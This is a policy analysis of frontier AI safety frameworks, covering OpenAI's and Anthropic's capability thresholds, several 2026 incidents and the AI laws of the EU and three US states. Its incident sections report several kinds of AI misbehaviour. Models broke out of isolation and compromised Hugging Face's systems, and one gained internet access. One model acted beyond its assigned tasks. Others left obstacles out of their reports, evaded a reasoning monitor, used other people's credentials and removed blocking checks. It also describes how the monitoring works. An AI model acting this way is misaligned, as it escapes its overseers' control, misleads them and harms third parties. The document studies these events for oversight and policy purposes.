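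It is also doubtful whether OpenAI has published a Critical standard. In its 1 September post, OpenAI says that safeguards for critical capabilities must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for the most dangerous work, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. These are useful goals, but OpenAI sets no minimum level of performance for them, and they apply only to cybersecurity. If a model reached Critical in biology, the post would give little guidance on what had to be in place before its development could continue.

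### What happened to the rewrite?

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, saying it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and combined monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. Two weeks later, it rated Astra using version 2's definition of Critical, so it appears not to have updated the framework in time.

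OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, although OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

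The September proposal would make the training run itself the trigger for a safety document. If the hypothetical model Linden scored below High in every Tracked Category, Version 2 would place no special restrictions on its training, but under the proposal OpenAI would still have to document why it was safe to continue. This would reduce the company's dependence on capability tests, which can underestimate a model. It would also create a lot of routine paperwork, and staff who have to write the document for every run may come to treat it as a formality.

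It is unclear whether OpenAI has completed the rewrite. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still covers the three Tracked Categories and the High and Critical levels. This shows that OpenAI was still rating new models the same way three months after announcing the rewrite. It doesn't prove that version 2 is still in force, because OpenAI could keep those labels in a new version.

### The Hugging Face breach

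During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. They were running with reduced safeguards so staff could measure their full hacking ability.

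The main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face was a research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model.

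OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then resumed this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The company said the new security work had been very costly and had delayed its research.

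No listed threshold clearly required these pauses when they began. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, but only a Critical rating halts development. Version 2's misalignment safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity apply to large-scale internal deployment, and a test in a research environment isn't obviously a deployment.

The breach exposed a problem with relying on capability ratings. Staff have to test a model before they can rate it, and a good test of hacking ability gives the model powerful tools and few restrictions. The model may therefore be at its most dangerous before the rules for its rating apply. A company can reduce this risk by treating every new model as highly dangerous from the start, but then the rating adds little protection until after the tests.

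Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards its products had at the time would have prevented the breach. If that is right, the company had the necessary technology but didn't apply it to its own research. A framework focused on external release encourages this pattern, because staff build the strongest protections for customers.

The research model was not being monitored. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A stricter threshold might not have helped, because staff would still have had to recognise that the model was close to it.

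OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described how this works:

- Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word.
- They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
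- If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it calls the safety, security and research teams.
- Those teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Unlike the framework's thresholds, the rule for when to apply it depends on a model's general capability, so a new model as capable as Sol needs monitoring even if nobody has yet tested it for a specific danger. Because of Astra's possible Critical rating, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of that model with tools.

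### The September pause

The new monitoring soon detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error during training on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported.

Monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. That seems slow compared with the 30-minute rule, although OpenAI may not have classed the alert among the most serious. The company then added two independent barriers to close the gap.

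OpenAI said it paused because its isolation had failed. A framework rule may also have applied, because version 2 requires sufficient safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and Astra had been Critical since 1 September. If a research model could reach the internet, the isolation around Astra was in doubt too. Read cautiously, the rule would therefore have required OpenAI to stop work on Astra until it understood the failure.

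The pause went further than that, covering the company's most capable models in general. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage the pause caused as a reason for common standards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. For example, a model with this problem might be asked to fix one program and also change a second one without permission. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back when it needed more time to meet safety standards.

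GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in tests seems to have set it apart from the models OpenAI released. Its capability alone can't explain why it was held back, because it was probably at a similar level to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rated both of those models Critical in cybersecurity, and released the first in September and the second in November.

Capability may still have mattered indirectly, because a Critical rating makes a model's behaviour more important, even if the company cites only the behaviour when it announces a delay. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical, version 2 required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI had said for GPT-6 Astra that these must cover unauthorised actions by the model. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions would be a good reason to find those safeguards insufficient. In a much weaker model, the same tendency would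 be an annoyance OpenAI could fix after release.

Good alignment results for one model are weak evidence about the next, even when the same company trains both. On 1 September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and said it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Less than a month later, OpenAI held back Astra's successor because it failed to stay within its authorised scope.

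It is hard to tell how much better GPT-6.2 Astra had to be. In the passages that thezvi quotes from its system card, OpenAI says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading a monitor of its reasoning. OpenAI released it anyway and may have had good reasons, such as stronger monitoring of the model's actions. But without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether the company held both models to the same standard.

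GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released after rating it High in AI self-improvement. Crossing that threshold did not visibly delay the release. Version 2 gave little reason to expect a delay, because a High rating in that category adds little to what the model's other ratings already required. OpenAI also increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment. thezvi welcomed the company's openness about the rating but did not expect these steps to be enough if it mattered most.

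### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, for which its policy sets no threshold. Like OpenAI with Astra, it kept its strongest hacking capabilities from the general public. A company can therefore hold back a dangerous capability it hasn't listed, which is useful when a danger develops faster than the rules. But OpenAI had to decide whether Astra met a published definition and whether its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's policy required neither judgement about cyber misuse, so the company could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking a cyber rule.

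### Reviews at every stage

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the company's protections for a model, from training to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

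| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections | What OpenAI checks before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and tests it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Not applicable, because this is where the model starts |
| Internal deployment | Lets staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
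| External deployment | Offers it to customers | Alignment, classifiers and later investigations | Further safety tests, resistance to attacks, and alerts from internal use |

OpenAI doesn't think it can rely on alignment alone during research, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. It puts several barriers around them and has teams of its most capable models try to escape. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay, which exists because the system briefly stores its permission to run a model. If the stopping system fails, frontier research models also stop.

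Research can be riskier than ordinary use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gave three reasons: the models haven't finished their safety training and reviews, nobody looks at each of the many actions they take in training, and researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids.

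OpenAI describes internal deployment as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before deploying a model internally, staff test whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and replay records of real programming work to see how it would behave. They also install the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that customers would face.

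That last measure goes further than version 2, which would have let OpenAI's staff use Linden without the misuse safeguards. Under the November rules, the same filters would apply to staff and the public.

The reviews can also hold back a model that reaches no capability threshold. If Linden had no High capability but often ignored its instructions, it could still fail the review before internal deployment, even though no Tracked Category would keep it from OpenAI's staff. The reviews therefore cover more of what happened in 2026 than the thresholds do, since they would apply to a breach of isolation by an unrated research model and to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

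The weakness of OpenAI's stage-by-stage decisions is that the company has said more about the kinds of evidence it considers than about how good the evidence must be. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them, but OpenAI has published no standard against which outsiders could check the results. A capability threshold at least has a definition that people can argue about.

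Evidence about behaviour is also hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also studies how models behave in real work and has AI auditors search for situations where a model misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress.

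In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice, so the scores were useful for comparing models. But the scores were less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave, which a reviewer needs to know before approving a release.

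Outside groups will now examine some of this evidence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

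Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. It will check, for example, whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether a model has attempted it during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

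thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

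## Does any law turn these categories into binding gates?

OpenAI and other developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but four laws now limit that freedom. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce severe risks, and the European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow a framework, but let each developer choose its own thresholds.

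| Law | In force | Dangers it covers | Must the company disclose? | Must it follow its own framework? | Can the law stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | Yes, mainly to the Commission | Yes, if it signed the Code | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes | Yes | Only where the company's framework would |
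| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California | Yes | Yes | Only where the company's framework would |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same as California | Yes, including audit results | Yes | Only where the company's framework would |

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come specifically from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

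*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

Article 55 requires mitigation but doesn't specify how much is enough, list dangerous capabilities, or define when a company must hold a model back. If a company released a model with weak filters on biological questions, the Commission would have to argue that the filters were inadequate.

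The company also doesn't need anyone's approval before release. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, but the company is responsible for carrying them out.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is much more specific. Independent experts wrote it to help companies show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, so it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties under the Act.

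The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act.

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four specified risks. The definitions below summarise the Code's text, which Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces on an unofficial site:

- **CBRN.** The model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to design or obtain.
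- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

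This list divides the dangers differently from most company frameworks. Automated AI research has no category of its own, but the Code lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible causes of loss of control. It also lists self-replication and deception, for which OpenAI has no thresholds. Signatories must also consider risks beyond these four, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

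### Tiers and the rule on proceeding

For each of the four specified risks, the Code requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though they may also take account of its tendencies. Signatories can use a different kind of test only for other risks, and only if tiers don't suit the danger.

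The Code requires at least one tier above the model's current level. OpenAI's Astra has already reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI needs a further cyber tier that Astra hasn't reached, in that framework or another document.

The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

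The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It may continue with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must:

- withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary
- add safeguards
- assess the risks again.

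Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reads this as a cycle that a company must repeat until every identified risk is acceptable.

A signatory therefore accepts both a deployment gate and a development gate. "Use" includes the company's own use, so the rule also covers internal deployment.

But each company defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk to accept, and the Code gives no figure for either. Two signatories could test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, and both follow the procedure.

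The Code makes up for some of this by requiring the company to explain its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before release, the company must write a report that justifies in detail why it accepts the risk, what would make that justification fail, and how it reached the decision. The report resembles a Google DeepMind safety case, except that a regulator can also read it.

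Some of the Code's other requirements are stricter than the companies' own rules. OpenAI's framework doesn't say which attackers its security must withstand, whereas the Code's signatories must name them and include company insiders. Signatories must also have independent experts evaluate the model, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. But they don't have to secure a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so another company's open release can lower the requirements, as it can under OpenAI's marginal risk clause.

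### What if a signatory's framework omits manipulation?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all signed the Code, but none of them has a threshold for manipulation in its main safety framework. Under the Code, each must still work out how its models could enable manipulation, test for it, and define measurable tiers.

Suppose a signatory sets a tier at the point where, in a controlled experiment, a model changes political opinions twice as much as a professional campaigner does. If its next model reached that tier, the company might limit the number of political conversations per account. It would then have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and could not release the model if it wasn't.

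OpenAI could also set the tier so high that no model was likely to reach it soon. The Code lets OpenAI keep its view that persuasion is a poor reason to block a release, but requires the company to turn that view into a measurable standard and defend it to the AI Office.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation but sets no risk levels for it, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on measurable tiers. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail than it published, because signatories must submit an unredacted framework but may publish a summary instead.

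Anthropic also needs tiers for cyber offence, which its Responsible Scaling Policy lacks. It could define them in a separate document. A company's best-known framework therefore no longer covers everything that might block its models in Europe.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines.

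According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask the company to add safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Where necessary, it can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls these demands requests, but a company can be fined for ignoring one. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The EU can also cut off a company's access to its market, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

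The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not an infringement in itself. But a signatory that released a model despite an unacceptable risk would find it hard to argue that it had mitigated that risk, as Article 55 requires. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

If a company offers in talks with the AI Office to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision. For instance, OpenAI might offer to keep Astra's strongest hacking abilities from the public until its safeguards passed a particular test. If the Commission made that offer binding, OpenAI could no longer drop the condition by editing its framework.

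Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a dangerous one may already be on sale by the time officials have enough evidence to act. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve weights that others have downloaded.

The Act's coverage of models that never reach the market is less clear. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI, for example, never planned to release the main research model behind the Hugging Face breach. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but it's unclear whether it applies to a model that the company doesn't intend to sell.

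The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

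Much will depend on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a company's reasoning. The Associated Press reported in July that the office was gaining 38 staff. The experts who led the work on the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone. They had drafted the chapter with only 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

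### California makes companies follow their own rules

The United States had no federal law of this kind when New York finalised its own in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

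California's SB 53 was the first state law on frontier AI. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the governor had earlier vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. A summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not manipulation, as examples of the catastrophic risks that a company must address.

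The law's disclosure rules require developers to post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries give officials some information about internal use, which many deployment gates don't cover.

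The reporting duty can delay a launch until the report is ready, but it doesn't require the report to show that the model is safe.

California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement" and publish its framework. The duty to implement gives the law more force, because a developer that promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model and then releases it has broken the law as well as its promise.

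The effect depends on what the developer promised. If OpenAI released Linden without the safeguards its framework requires, California could act. If another developer had promised only to test for biological capability and publish the results, it could legally release Linden once it had done both.

Vague promises are also hard to enforce. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on this law, and OpenAI responded by disputing the complaint's reading of its framework. A state lawyer would have similar trouble proving that safeguards failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

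It may also matter which document counts as the framework. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes three months after that complaint. If only that document has legal force, OpenAI might be able to legally break a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendments brought it close to California's law. The final law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but omits the independent audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

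The law also lets a new state office write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could make the requirements more specific, but a ban on releasing certain models would go well beyond a law that mainly requires developers to publish and follow safety plans.

Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, shares with the other two states' laws a duty to "implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, according to DLA Piper (2026). Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

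The audit addresses a weakness in the other two laws. Officials may never learn that a company breached its framework, because most of the evidence is inside the company. An auditor with access to internal records could check, for example, whether staff finished the required tests before a release. Developers must also publish audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

But these audits check compliance, so a company that followed weak rules perfectly would pass. A yearly audit will also often come after the release it examines.

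The financial penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts New York's limit at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. A company that expected to earn far more than that from an early release would have more reason to worry about its reputation, or the consequences of a public finding, than about the fine.

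## What are the arguments for hard gates, graded levels and reporting?

The American state laws enforce whatever rules a developer has written for itself, so the kind of rule it chooses matters a lot. A hard gate blocks a release until safeguards are good enough. Graded levels attach lighter duties to lesser dangers. With a reporting rule, the developer publishes what it finds and decides case by case. Supporters of these designs disagree mostly about how companies behave once a safety rule becomes expensive.

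### Deciding before the pressure arrives

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had finished a powerful chatbot but had no published rule about when to release it. Amodei held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, holding the chatbot back probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei still suspected that the decision was right, but told the magazine "it's not totally clear-cut".

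A hard gate lets a company make this kind of decision in advance. Its leaders agree to the rule while the dangerous model is still hypothetical and they lose nothing by agreeing to delay it. Once the model exists, they only have to decide whether it meets the description and whether the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic had such a rule by February 2025, when its safety staff warned Amodei shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. If the model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the policy required a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release. Amodei ordered more tests, as Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts from Bloomberg's reporting. After almost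 a week, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful, but a delay of days is weak evidence of whether a company would accept one of several months.

A gate also lets outsiders check compliance. If a company promises not to release a model like Linden without certain safeguards, and then releases it without them, critics can point to the broken promise. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, argue that Anthropic's old commitment to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate protection would do more damage to its reputation. An actual pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act.

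Gates also give staff who want to launch a product a reason to finish its safeguards by launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists this "forcing function" among the policy's past successes.

Amodei also hoped that Anthropic's promises would push competitors to make similar ones and eventually inspire binding rules. Eleven other companies have since adopted comparable frameworks, and Williams and Freund say these frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Governments were also pressing companies to adopt such frameworks, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

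### How gates weaken

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what OpenAI's own rule meant. Critics often complain that capability thresholds are vague in this way. LawAI, a legal research organisation, partly defends thresholds in general. It argues that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is arbitrary, since 66 is hardly more dangerous, but that laws still need limits. The comparison works for a limit that is arbitrary but precise. Police can measure a car's speed, but there is no agreed way to measure "meaningful help" to a novice.

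The cost of crossing a threshold also gives a company a motive not to declare that it has crossed one. According to GovAI, this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk if the company had avoided declaring them crossed. Even without lying, staff who hope that a model is below the threshold can ask for another study or choose the more convenient of two reasonable interpretations.

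Anthropic's record fits the argument. In early 2026, Anthropic struggled to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research, and decided that the model could not. In November, it declared that a more demanding threshold had been met, under new rules that mostly require research projects and reports once a threshold is crossed. But AI had also improved a great deal by then, so the rule change may not explain the difference.

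Companies can also loosen their requirements as their models approach the thresholds. Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it released its first model under that standard. In February 2026, it dropped the threshold for entry-level research, which it had found hard to apply to Opus 4.6. It kept only one research threshold, equivalent to the next one up, and removed the requirement to write a case on misalignment at the lower one.

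Companies change some rules because they have learned more about the risks. Anthropic says it set its original threshold for autonomous replication to have *some* threshold while it worked to understand the threats better. It later concluded that models at that level did not need ASL-3 protection. A company that could never correct a bad threshold would be reluctant to set one. But when a company loosens a rule just before the rule would constrain it, outsiders struggle to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. Applying looser rules only to models that the company has not yet begun to train would partly address this.

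Anthropic's promise to pause was also softer than many people believed. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. They report that some people lost trust in the company because it had let them think the commitment was binding.

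These weaknesses are serious, but most of them arise because the same company writes the rule, runs the tests and bears the consequences of the result. They are better arguments for having an outsider write the rule or run the tests than for abandoning gates.

### Lighter duties for lesser dangers

With a single gate, a company treats two almost identical models very differently if only one of them crosses the line. With graded levels, it can start with cheap measures while a danger is small. Suppose an early version of Linden could coach only people with doctorates through making a pathogen. Its developer might filter questions about laboratory work without yet paying for the strongest protection of the weights. By the time a later version could coach undergraduates, staff would have months of experience with the filter and would know some of its faults.

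Smaller steps also give developers less reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, because each crossing imposes a smaller burden. Anthropic used such a step in 2024, when it turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint" for further testing. Its current policy has few intermediate steps, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards. There is a good case for adding them, since the existing research threshold is hard to measure and may trigger safeguards late.

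A company can also vary its safeguards by user. In 2024, Anthropic required a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards to pass intensive red-teaming before general access. For its own staff and sufficiently trusted users, it required access controls and monitoring instead. This lets those users do useful work with the model before the company has finished the hardest safeguard, protection against determined strangers.

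The main objection to graded levels is that they leave reviewers wide discretion. If reviewers can approve a model with whatever safeguards they consider proportionate, outsiders cannot point to a failed test. Google DeepMind's reviewers have this discretion because its framework does not quantify the difference between significant and severe harm. A company can also avoid a hard gate by substituting a lower level. Anthropic's checkpoint gave the company earlier warning, but it replaced a rule that applied stronger safeguards automatically.

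A developer can reduce this discretion by writing down the minimum it will do at each level. Meta's numerical targets show that this is possible, though some are lenient. But a level with a fixed minimum is a small gate, and people can dispute whether a model has reached it, just as they can with a hard gate. Graded levels are therefore more convincing as steps toward a gate than as a replacement for one.

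### Reports and room to learn

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, described a dilemma in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). The risks of AI are poorly understood, so premature rules could obstruct progress without making anyone safer. But research could take decades to mature, and the risks might be high in the meantime.

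Karnofsky's answer was to develop safety rules the way AI companies develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing its problems and continuing to improve it. He compared "if-then commitments", in which a company says what it will do if a model acquires a given capability, to a minimum viable product. Such commitments are often vague and poorly justified at first. He thought critics should spend less time on this lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

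This argument supports provisional rules, which can include gates. But it makes frequent revision look healthy, whereas critics of gates see such revision as retreat. Karnofsky's own test helps to distinguish learning from retreat, since a company that is learning should be able to name the question it is answering with the revision.

One argument for reporting is that a company's staff have less reason to play down the dangers they find if the company can continue after admitting them. Under a hard gate, it would have to stop. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

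Williams and Freund compare three things that Anthropic could have done with its promise to pause:

- It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing the ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
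- It could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more.

They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that the company won't follow. They first reacted negatively to the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They especially valued the coverage of internal models and the explanations of why Anthropic decided to proceed, which they said no other frontier company provided in a structured way.

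Their list of options leaves out intermediate ones that their own criticisms point to. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval for any release above a certain capability level. Neither would have required a company to stop while its rivals continued. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

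One objection to reporting is that it doesn't require developers to pause. GovAI's reviewers accept that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They think that if Anthropic reported an unacceptable risk and still defended the release, it would not face the same reaction as if it had broken a promise to pause.

A company can also write a report that satisfies the rules and reveals little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that existing risk reports have often been alarming and embarrassing for the companies, which is evidence that they can be candid. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already has one document for California's law and another for its own decisions.

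Outside review can answer some of this. METR used its access to Anthropic's private evidence to question whether the company had already crossed the research threshold, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's opinion. But even a highly critical review only informs the company's decision. Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws that require disclosure but says that, because AI is advancing so quickly, "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

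### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds?

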